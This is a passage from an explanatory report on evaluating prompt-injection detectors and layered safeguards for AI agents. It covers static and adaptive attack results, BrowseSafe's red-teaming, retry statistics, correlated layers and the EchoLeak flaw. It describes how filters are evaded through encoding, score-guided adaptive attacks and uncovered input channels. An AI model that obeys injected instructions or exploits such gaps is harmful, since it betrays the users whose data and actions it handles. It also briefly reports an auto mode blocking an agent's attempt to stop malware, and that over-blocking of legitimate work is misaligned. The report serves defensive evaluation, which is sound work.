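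It also needs the false positive rate. One ready-made detector, DeBERTa-PI, caught 97% of the disguised attacks but also flagged 80% of Shire and Kim's harmless security prompts.

### New domains, formats and languages

To test new domains, Shire and Kim had a language model write 250 attacks in the vocabulary of each of four fields. DistilBERT, a compact language model they had fine-tuned as a detector, caught 99.9% of the attacks in medicine, 99.2% in law and 100% in finance, but 43.5% in code. The average of 86% is well below the rates in the first three fields and about twice the rate in code.

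The result for code also varied a lot between the five trained copies of the detector, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The much simpler word-statistics detector caught 91.6% of the same attacks, so they were detectable. Shire and Kim don't establish why DistilBERT failed. For a team building a coding assistant, the cause matters less than the fact that the main test, where DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.983, didn't reveal the failure.

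Page format can affect detection even when the text of the attack stays the same. An agent may receive a web page as HTML, as Markdown (a plainer text format) or as an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers prepare for screen readers. Chen and colleagues converted each page into all three formats and checked that the injection survived. The recall of their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, calculated from its accuracy and FPR, was about 98% on HTML, 94% on Markdown and 92% on accessibility trees. Its FPR rose from 1.4% on HTML to 7.4% on Markdown. With this detector, a team that tests on HTML and then switches its agent to Markdown would get about five times as many false alarms and miss about three times as many attacks.

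The effect of the format also depends on the attack family. On Markdown, recall was 14 to 16 points lower for three families, including attempts to give the model a new role, but only 4 points lower for explicit requests to ignore earlier instructions. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% in at least one of the three formats. Running the detector on all three would catch more attacks, but it would also give each harmless page three chances to set off a false alarm.

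Real multilingual attacks may differ from a translated test set. In 24% of the pairs in BrowseSafe++, the injection shares no language with the page around it, usually because the injection is in English and the page is in another language. A team that translates both the pages and the attacks in its English test will miss this combination. PIDS-Bench doesn't cover it either, since all its prompts are in English.

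### Confidence on the attacks that get through

Recall doesn't show how the detector scored the attacks it missed. A miss just below the threshold is less worrying than one with a score near zero, because a system can send borderline items to a slower check. Biswas measured how close missed attacks came to the threshold.

He tested three released detectors: one from ProtectAI and the larger and smaller versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each, he set the threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless standalone prompts, then kept it fixed while he changed the attacks. Two of the attack sets place an instruction inside a document. The instruction inserts harmful content such as a scam in the first set, and changes how the model responds in the second, for instance by making it answer in another language. The table gives the miss rates.

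| Detector | Jailbreaks | Standalone injections | Harmful content in a document | Changed behaviour in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 14% | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1% | 53% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 8% | 84% | 90% | 97% |

Biswas then calculated a severity score, which is the average of 1 − p over the attacks the detector missed, where p is the detector's probability that an item is an attack. A score near 1 means that the detector rated the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. Severity was at least 0.99 in every case with enough misses to measure.

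That figure is less striking than it seems because the thresholds were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028, and a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold. Any attack that the larger Prompt Guard 2 misses therefore has a severity above 0.996. Biswas points this out and adds that the missed attacks mostly scored well below the threshold, at about 0.001 to 0.007 on average. A rule that sends uncertain items to a second check would still not have sent these attacks there.

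His comparison of two calibration errors is more informative. A detector is well calibrated if, among the items it scores around 0.7, about 70% are attacks. The usual pooled calibration error groups all items by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of attacks, with larger groups counting for more. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on harmful content in documents, this error was low over all items, at 0.062, but it was 0.907 on the attacks alone.

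The two numbers are consistent because the test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Harmless documents with scores near zero are almost perfectly calibrated, and they make up most of the average. The 60 attacks can add at most 60/838, or about 0.07, to the pooled error, however badly the detector scores them. Among a million items, they could add at most 0.00006. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, a detector could therefore score every attack near zero and still pass a calibration audit.

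An error of 0.907 on the attacks means their average score was 0.093, so at most about 19% of them could have scored 0.5 or higher. A team that kept the common default threshold of 0.5 would therefore have missed at least four in five attacks. The much lower threshold in the table caught 78% of the attacks, but it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents, far above the intended 1%.

Resetting the threshold on the new documents does not always help. When Biswas did this for ProtectAI's detector, again allowing 1% false alarms, it missed 98% or more of the attacks in both document sets, because harmless documents often scored higher than attacks. A language model that he prompted as a judge missed 80.5% of the behaviour-changing attacks at its fixed threshold, but it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents and had an AUC of 0.91. Its scores were usually higher for attacks than for harmless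 documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. A team whose detector fails on new data should check whether attacks score higher than harmless documents before it decides whether to move the threshold or replace the detector.

A missed attack does harm only if it works on the model behind the filter. Biswas ran the 210 document attacks against two small open models, which had to summarise each document and had no other defence. About 41% of the attacks succeeded on the first model and 43% on the second. Of the attacks that succeeded on the first and second models respectively, ProtectAI's detector had missed 64% and 68%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed 60% and 53%, and the smaller one had missed 97% and 98%. These shares are close to each detector's miss rate on all 210 attacks, so the detectors were about as likely to miss an attack that succeeded as one that failed.

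"Most successful attacks" is a fair summary, though the 53% has a 95% interval of 43% to 63%. All of the document attacks come from one public collection, and a stronger model would probably have resisted more of them. Biswas initially counted instructions such as a request to recommend a book as attacks, but removed them because a detector is arguably right to score them low. Others might define attacks differently, which would change the miss rates.

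Good detection does not guarantee resistance, either. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in a separate run, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. This supports using a separate check, since a model may recognise an attack when it is only classifying and still obey it during a task. It also means a team can't use a model's detection score to estimate how well the model will resist injections as an agent.

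### BrowseSafe and its headline figure

Perplexity released a detector called BrowseSafe in late 2025 to protect agents that work in a web browser. To build the accompanying benchmark, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (*BrowseSafe*, 2025) took text from real websites, removed identifying details and wrapped the text in realistic HTML. They used scripts and language models to insert attacks into some of the pages. The benchmark has 14,719 pages, 3,680 of them for testing, and covers 11 attack types. Both harmless and attacked pages contain distractors, which are harmless elements, such as invisible form fields, that resemble places where attackers hide text.

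Across more than 20 models, average balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the filter lets through) fell from 90.2% on pages without distractors to 81.2% on pages with three. It was also lower for attacks phrased to blend in with the page (74.6%) than for explicit commands (84.9%). A test that used only explicit commands on pages without distractors would have overstated how well all of these models perform.

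BrowseSafe, Perplexity's filter, missed about 16% of the attacks in its own test. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in the benchmark's dataset card, *BrowseSafe-Bench*, give a recall of 84.1% and a balanced accuracy of 91.2%, which together imply a false positive rate of about 1.7%. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported that nearly 10% of attacks get past the filter, based on the company's claim of a 91% detection rate, but the 91% is most likely balanced accuracy.

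The Decoder also reported that multilingual attacks lower the detection rate to 76%. This number is again a balanced accuracy, averaged over all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested rather than measured for BrowseSafe. It was the lowest average of any attack type, compared with 85.0% for attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions. Multilingual attacks are therefore harder for detectors in general, but a team can't use the 76% to work out how many of them BrowseSafe would miss.

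*Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports an outside test run within weeks by researchers at the security company Lasso. They used automated tools to encode and disguise attacks, and BrowseSafe passed about 36% of them as safe, often with high confidence. It consistently caught one kind of encoding but missed several others, as one would expect if only some of them were common in its training data. The 36% does not contradict Perplexity's 16%, because the attacks were different. Lasso says its researchers used standard techniques and needed only hours. But they concentrated on encoded and disguised text, and the article doesn't state how many prompts they tried, so the figure is better read as evidence of a gap than as an estimate of BrowseSafe's miss rate in use.

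Perplexity's follow-up, BrowseSafe++, addresses a more basic limitation: Zhang and colleagues had generated the attacks themselves. In BrowseSafe++, 32,187 of the 38,675 page pairs contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. This is much closer to what a filter will face. But the candidate pages came from an existing classifier and a list of suspicious text patterns, so the benchmark lacks any attack that both missed. Measured recall on these real-world attacks can therefore still be too high, because the missing attacks may be the hardest to detect.

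Each of these injections is labeled with the date the agent encountered it. A team with similar records could train a filter on data from before a certain month and test it on later data. This is about as close as a static test can come to conditions after release.

### The claim a good result supports

Suppose the team with the invented detector wants to record its result before release. "Recall of 93.4%" is true but leaves out nearly everything a reader would need. A supportable version would be:

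*At a threshold of 0.62, which flags 0.1% of our harmless English email, version 4 caught 392 of 400 direct overrides, 291 of 300 role-play attacks, 190 of 200 false-context attacks and 57 of 60 encoded attacks. It caught 4 of 40 fake tool results, a family absent from its training data. No test attack is a reworded copy of a training item.*

This claim applies only to the named attack families, on this kind of data, at this threshold. If the team retrains the detector, moves the threshold or feeds it web pages instead of email, it has to run the test again. Because every attack in the test was fixed in advance, the team can't use the counts to predict what happens when an attacker sees one attempt fail and changes the next.

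## Tests by attackers who adapt to the filter

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence's behaviour. In an adaptive test, a person or program plays that attacker, and the tester counts how often the attack works. A static test averages over the filter's strong and weak points, but an adaptive attacker soon stops trying the strong points. The same filter can therefore score very differently on the two tests.

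### Why retries change the question

Recall is an average over a collection of attacks, but an attacker who can retry needs only one input that works, provided they can find it with the time and money they are willing to spend.

The invented detector had an overall recall of 93.4% but caught only 4 of 40 fake tool results. Suppose an attacker begins with direct overrides, 98% of which the detector catches. After a few failures, they try other types of attack and soon switch to fake tool results. From then on, the detector's recall against this attacker is 10%.

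Retries help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for false alarms over a session. With p at 1%, this is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, here 100. Whether this deters an attacker depends partly on the money or labor each attempt requires. If an automated attempt costs a cent, a working attack costs about a dollar. If each attempt takes an hour of skilled work, a working attack takes about 100 hours, and many attackers will go elsewhere.

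The attacker can also reuse a working attack, which reduces the effort needed per victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that a single injected passage on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it.

### What a test has to state

An attack success rate from an adaptive test is hard to interpret without four facts:

- What the attacker knows, which may include the filter's design, the agent's instructions and the user's task.
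- What feedback the attacker gets after each attempt.
- How many attempts the attacker makes, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. A scenario is one combination of a user's task, an environment and an attacker's goal, and the attacker breaks it if any attempt succeeds.
- Whether success means getting past the filter or making the whole system do what the attacker wanted.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. With the most access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can watch its internal computations. With less, the attacker sees output scores, and with the least, only the final output. In practice, seeing scores helps an attacker much more than seeing only verdicts. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a revised attack lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.70. An attacker who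 sees only verdicts can't tell that the revision helped, because the filter blocks both versions, but one who sees scores can.

Test results depend on how success is defined, because an attack has to evade the filter and also hijack the model. If the filter blocks everything it flags, the hijacking rate can't exceed the evasion rate and may be much lower. A vendor who reports only the hijacking rate may be crediting the filter with stopping attacks that the model resisted. If a critic reports only the evasion rate, it may include attacks that would have done no harm.

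### Results against published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used several automated attackers that revised their attempts based on the results, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They chose the attacker they expected to do best against each defence, and checked the successes by hand. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences.

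Some defences have been tested against both static and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark. Two that rearrange or mark the prompt allowed as few as 1% of the static attacks to succeed, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. A team with only the static results would have thought these defences nearly solved the problem.

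Four of the twelve defences were filters. After each attempt, the automated attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, another small classifier. Human competitors also produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting.

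Many of the successful injections did not look harmful or openly try to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that the detectors could not flag such text, especially without its context, unless they also flagged far more harmless text. Lowering the threshold is therefore not much of a remedy, because it would raise more false alarms. Attacks still got through when the researchers combined several guardrails. The researchers nevertheless consider detectors a useful part of a wider defence because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

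The study also found that keeping one defence, MELON, secret gave only a little protection. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task to check whether the tool's output alone leads the model to the same actions, so it relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. The automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

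People can find attacks that an automated search misses. On a subset of the scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors, as a group, succeeded 100% of the time. One competitor alone might not have achieved this, but an attack that one person finds can soon be available to others, so the group's result is relevant to a filter with many users.

Nasr and colleagues published the work at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, but they ran the experiments in 2025, and some models have since become much harder to hijack. If the same four filters protected a newer model, attacks would probably succeed less often, but the filters themselves would be no harder to evade.

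*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, reached a similar result. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. The researchers tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small open models, but left out two defences for the second agent because they did not suit it. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence tested on each agent. Protect AI's detector, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

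Part of this increase came from better attacks on the model rather than weaknesses in the defences, because the researchers had optimised the attacks against both. On the agent built on Llama 3, the original attacks succeeded 9% of the time with no defence, while the adapted ones succeeded more than half the time with a defence in place.

Zhan and colleagues also tried each adapted attack against the other defences. Usually the attack made for a defence worked best against it, and for the strongest defences the difference was large. Attacks adapted to an earlier filter are therefore only a static test of a new one, so a team that changes its detector needs someone to adapt attacks to the new version.

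### How much access real attackers have

People often respond to such results by saying that real attackers don't have these advantages. Anthropic's own tests let the attacker optimise directly against the test scenarios and try each one many times. Anthropic calls this "deliberately permissive", since real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection each time they retry.

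This reply is strong when the attacker needs to know the setting. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew the agent's exact prompt and the user's task. Someone who hides an injection in a public web page usually doesn't know which agent will read it, what the user asked for or which tools the agent has. Each failed attempt against a live service may also raise a flag, and a team that investigates flags can block the sender before the next attempt.

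Checking logs for repeated attempts is much less effective when anyone can download the detector. An attacker can run Prompt Guard or Protect AI's detector on their own computer, read its exact scores and make as many attempts as they like without appearing in the team's logs. They still have to hijack the model, but if the agent is a commercial product, they can often buy an account and practise on that. The team's logs may therefore show only the last few attempts.

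Attackers with less access have also succeeded. The competitors in the study by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case tested, even with limited information and feedback. MELON failed most of the time against an attacker that didn't know it was in use. Lasso's researchers found disguised attacks that BrowseSafe passed as safe within hours, although they tested only whether attacks evaded the filter, not whether they hijacked an agent.

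Nasr and colleagues say they allowed a generous computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that if a cluster of rented processors can defeat a defence in a day, the defence is not secure in the sense that cryptography is. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness. But a team deciding whether to release a filter also wants to know how much work the filter adds for an attacker, and an attack success rate above 90% with no limit on computing doesn't measure that.

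The 90% figures are therefore good evidence that the filter does not withstand an attacker who studies it, though they don't reliably predict how often attacks will succeed in production. A team can better estimate that rate by running the same test twice, once giving the attacker a copy of the detector and its scores, and once allowing only what an outsider could see and a realistic number of attempts.

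### Success over repeated attempts

The effect of repeated attempts needs to be measured directly because the formula that assumes attempts are independent often gives the wrong answer. A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan shows this. Participants in a competition attacked frontier models in 28 scenarios that involved coding, computer use or other tools. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic then ran these attacks on its models without added safeguards and estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

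For Claude Opus 5, the reported chance of a successful attack was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% over 15. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance over 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Rounding explains only part of the gap, because even a rate of 0.15% for one attempt, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

The rest probably comes from differences between scenarios. Successes can cluster in a few weak scenarios, just as false alarms can cluster in a few users' sessions. Later attempts then add little because they target scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or where none will.

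If all the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in one of the 28 scenarios, an average success rate of 0.2% per attempt would mean a 5.6% rate in that scenario. An attacker would then have a 58% chance of succeeding there at least once in 15 attempts, and the average over all 28 scenarios would be 2.1%. Other uneven patterns would give similar totals, so this doesn't prove that only one scenario was vulnerable. But the average after 15 attempts can be as low as 2% even when the attacker is more likely than not to succeed in one of the scenarios.

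Other results differ from the formula in the same direction, often by more. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical computer-use test come from VentureBeat. The other rows come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Reported |
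|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

A team that calculates the risk over repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate would overestimate it in every row. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would be a far worse mistake because it would understate the risk. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 63% over 100 attempts.

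The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. The Gray Swan attacks were chosen before Anthropic ran them on Opus 5, so they represent an attacker who retries without learning from failures. Someone attacking Opus 5 directly could use each failure to improve the next attempt, so their chance of success could rise faster than the formula predicts. Anthropic makes a related point when it says the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model during the competition.

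### Developers' results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's adaptive tests of Opus 5 show how much protection its filters add. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes, and the attacker was Shade, a red-teaming tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks automatically with some human guidance. In the browser test, the safeguard was auto mode, which adds an action filter, and the attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. The table gives the results with extended thinking.

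| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

In the coding test without safeguards, fewer than six attempts in a thousand succeeded, but those successes broke a third of the scenarios. The probes reduced both figures by about two-thirds. Shade had optimised its attacks against earlier models on the same scenarios before Anthropic ran them on Opus 5, so an attacker who optimised attacks against Opus 5 from the start might have done better.

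The two ways of counting lead to different conclusions in the computer-use test. The probes cut successful attempts from 15 to 7 out of 2,800, but all the successes were in one scenario both times, and an attacker with 200 attempts broke that scenario with or without the probes. The probes about doubled the number of attempts an attacker needs on average, which matters only if the attacker can't make that many.

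Small differences between scenario counts may also be noise. Shade broke 11 coding scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 with probes on and 8 without them, although the share of successful attempts was slightly lower with probes (0.41%, compared with 0.45%). Attacks on a few scenarios probably succeed so rarely that they work in one run of 200 attempts and not in the next. The probes are unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable.

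The browser results are the best evidence in the card that a filter can stop many attacks. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8. With auto mode, they succeeded in none against Mythos 5 and one against Opus 4.8. Because attacks on both models often succeeded without safeguards, most of the protection must have come from the filters.

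Other safeguards have achieved much less. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's previous safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the success rate across 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Saying that a product "has safeguards" is therefore of little use without the attack success rates with and without them.

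OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, which OpenAI also used to train Astra to resist injections. The high score may therefore show partly that Astra has learned to resist this particular attacker. OpenAI guarded against this in its test of known jailbreaks by generating half the prompts with an attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

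The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models depends on the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates on OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, the order is reversed, with rates over 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A customer looking for the most resistant of the three would choose Luna based on the first test and Sol based on the second.

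Astra also did well on attacks from outside OpenAI. On a Gray Swan benchmark, its estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra's rate is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Anthropic used 1,130 from an earlier selection. Sol's rate was 27.0% on OpenAI's set and 20.0% on Anthropic's, so the sets probably differ in difficulty. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without added safeguards.

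The newest models mostly continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But it also refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic tested as coding and computer-use agents, so better resistance to injections doesn't imply more caution in general. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported in October that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark it was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly in graphical computer use. A team that switches to a cheaper model behind the same filter should therefore repeat the test in the setting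 where its agent will work.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43, which is the 95% upper bound by the rule of three (3/129).

The bound applies to scenarios with ten attempts each. Ten attempts at the same scenario share a task, a page and a goal, so they are far from independent, and a team cannot count all 1,290 attempts separately to claim a bound of 0.23%. The 129 scenarios that Anthropic ran without extended thinking are the same scenarios, so a team cannot add them to the sample either. An attacker with 200 attempts, the number in the coding and computer-use tests, might also succeed in some scenarios where ten attempts failed.

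More importantly, the rule of three assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones. Anthropic selected the 129 environments and filled them with attacks from professional red-teamers, but attackers outside the test choose whichever attacks work. Suppose a new family of attacks makes up 10% of next year's attacks and succeeds half the time, while every attack of the tested kind still fails. The bound would still hold for the tested kind, but the overall success rate would be 5%, more than twice the bound.

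Anthropic describes the attackers in these tests as refining their attacks through interactions with the model. An attacker who could also see which actions auto mode refuses would learn things about the filter that interacting with the model alone doesn't reveal. To test for this, the team has to show its attackers the filter's decisions and let them keep trying.

Running more scenarios of the same kind would lower the bound, to 0.1% if there were 3,000 scenarios and no attack succeeded. The bound would still not apply to kinds of attack that nobody tried.

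## The risk that remains behind a filter

Residual risk is the harm a team should still expect with the filter and every other safeguard in place. The attack success rate covers only part of it. It leaves out how much damage each successful attack does, as well as harm that involves no attack, such as a false alarm that stops something important.

### Where the remaining harm comes from

The most obvious remaining risk comes from attacks that the detector scores below the threshold. The invented detector missed 36 of 40 fake tool results, so an assistant behind it would rely only on the model's own resistance to most attacks of that kind.

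Other attacks never reach the detector. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and social media posts among the places where its browser agent may encounter hostile instructions. If a team connects its filter to the email tool and later adds a calendar tool, an injection in an invitation may go straight to the model. The same happens if the injection is in the part of a long thread that a detector's 512-token window cuts off, or in an image when the detector reads only text. A recall test won't reveal these gaps because it runs the detector on every attack. If a filter scans 80% of the outside text that the model reads and catches 95% of the attacks in it, it catches 76% of all attacks when they are spread evenly, and fewer once attackers notice the gap and target the other 20%.

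Content can also do harm without containing a recognisable instruction. Suppose a customer falsely tells a support agent that a refund never arrived, and the agent pays it again. The customer's message may be worded exactly like an honest complaint. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters on incoming text usually miss the fully developed ones. Detecting these attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Under Kale and Vishwanath's definition, a plain lie isn't an injection, so a test set of injections would leave it out.

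A false alarm does harm when the blocked item mattered. If the filter withholds an email saying that a flight has been moved earlier, the user may miss the flight. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs of a security demonstration in August 2026, Claude Code's auto mode blocked an agent's attempts to stop a malicious program.

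People may also take more risks because a filter exists. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of a successful attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per hour of unattended work. If users then leave the agent alone for ten hours instead of one, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents longer unattended work as a benefit of the filter. But the filter can also protect users who were taking more risk before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and users who move from that setting to auto mode gain protection. To learn which effect is larger, a team would have to compare total harm before and after release, because harm per session can fall while people run more and longer sessions.

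### Layers that miss the same attacks

Teams often respond to missed attacks by adding another layer. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first lets through, so together they miss 1%. If both layers miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%.

The assumption of independence matters more with every added layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates a one in ten billion chance that a set of safeguards all fail, assuming they fail independently. Ten layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but would still miss 10% if they all missed the same attacks.

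Most pairs of layers probably fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that receive the same input. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each layer has a miss rate of 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 therefore gives a joint miss rate of 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected if the misses were independent. The second layer is still worth having because it catches about two-thirds of the attacks that the first misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces the risk whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through.

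Two layers can have correlated errors even if they work in different ways, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 80% of attacks are easy to detect and 20% are hard, and each layer misses 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both layers miss 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25% of attacks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all attacks.

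*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures this dependence for action filters. The test treats the agent as already hijacked and includes 560 proposed actions that a filter should block. Of the five layers tested, one is a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the other four are language models prompted as judges. The table counts an action as caught if a layer sends it to a human for review.

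| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted together if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each of the two judges missed about 59 actions, and both missed 29 of the same ones, so a second judge caught only about half of what the first let through. The rule layer missed seven of the actions that its partner missed, about as many as expected if their errors were independent. The pattern was the same with a judge from another vendor, so using judges from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap arises because some actions are harder to judge, and estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

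A layer's miss rate is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that had got past any of the four possible groups of three judges. By the same count, the original rules caught 17 to 28 of the actions each group had missed, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. The original rules' advantage over a fourth judge was much smaller when reviews counted as catches. A team can measure what a new layer adds only by running all the layers on the same attacks and counting how many get past every one.

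The near-independence of rules and judges may not hold elsewhere. The rule layer missed 52.9% of actions from fields that the default rules did not target. On a third-party collection where every layer missed most cases, rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence in their misses. Yang also did not test an adaptive attacker, who could search for an action that gets past both layers, much as attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues got past combined guardrails.

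The model's own resistance to injection is another layer of defense. Biswas's detectors missed attacks that succeeded against the models about as often as attacks that failed, which suggests that the detectors' misses were nearly independent of the models' failures. He tested only two small models, though, so a team can't assume this for its own system.

When any layer can block an item, adding layers can reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms. Two layers with an FPR of 1% each have a combined FPR of about 2% if they flag different harmless items, but only 1% if they flag the same ones. The best pair would therefore miss different attacks but raise the same false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards against jailbreaks and found a false refusal rate of 83%, higher than the 60% predicted from the layers' separate results.

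### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. An attacker could get Copilot to leak internal company data by sending the user an email, even if the user didn't click on anything. Microsoft had already deployed a classifier to detect injections in outside content. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded this classifier and several safeguards behind it.

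Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, according to its record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The GCVE record lists no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

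Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install, but the repair took about five months. Aim reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft attempted a first fix in April and found related problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Anyone else who found the flaw in those months could have exploited it, so repair time is part of the residual risk.

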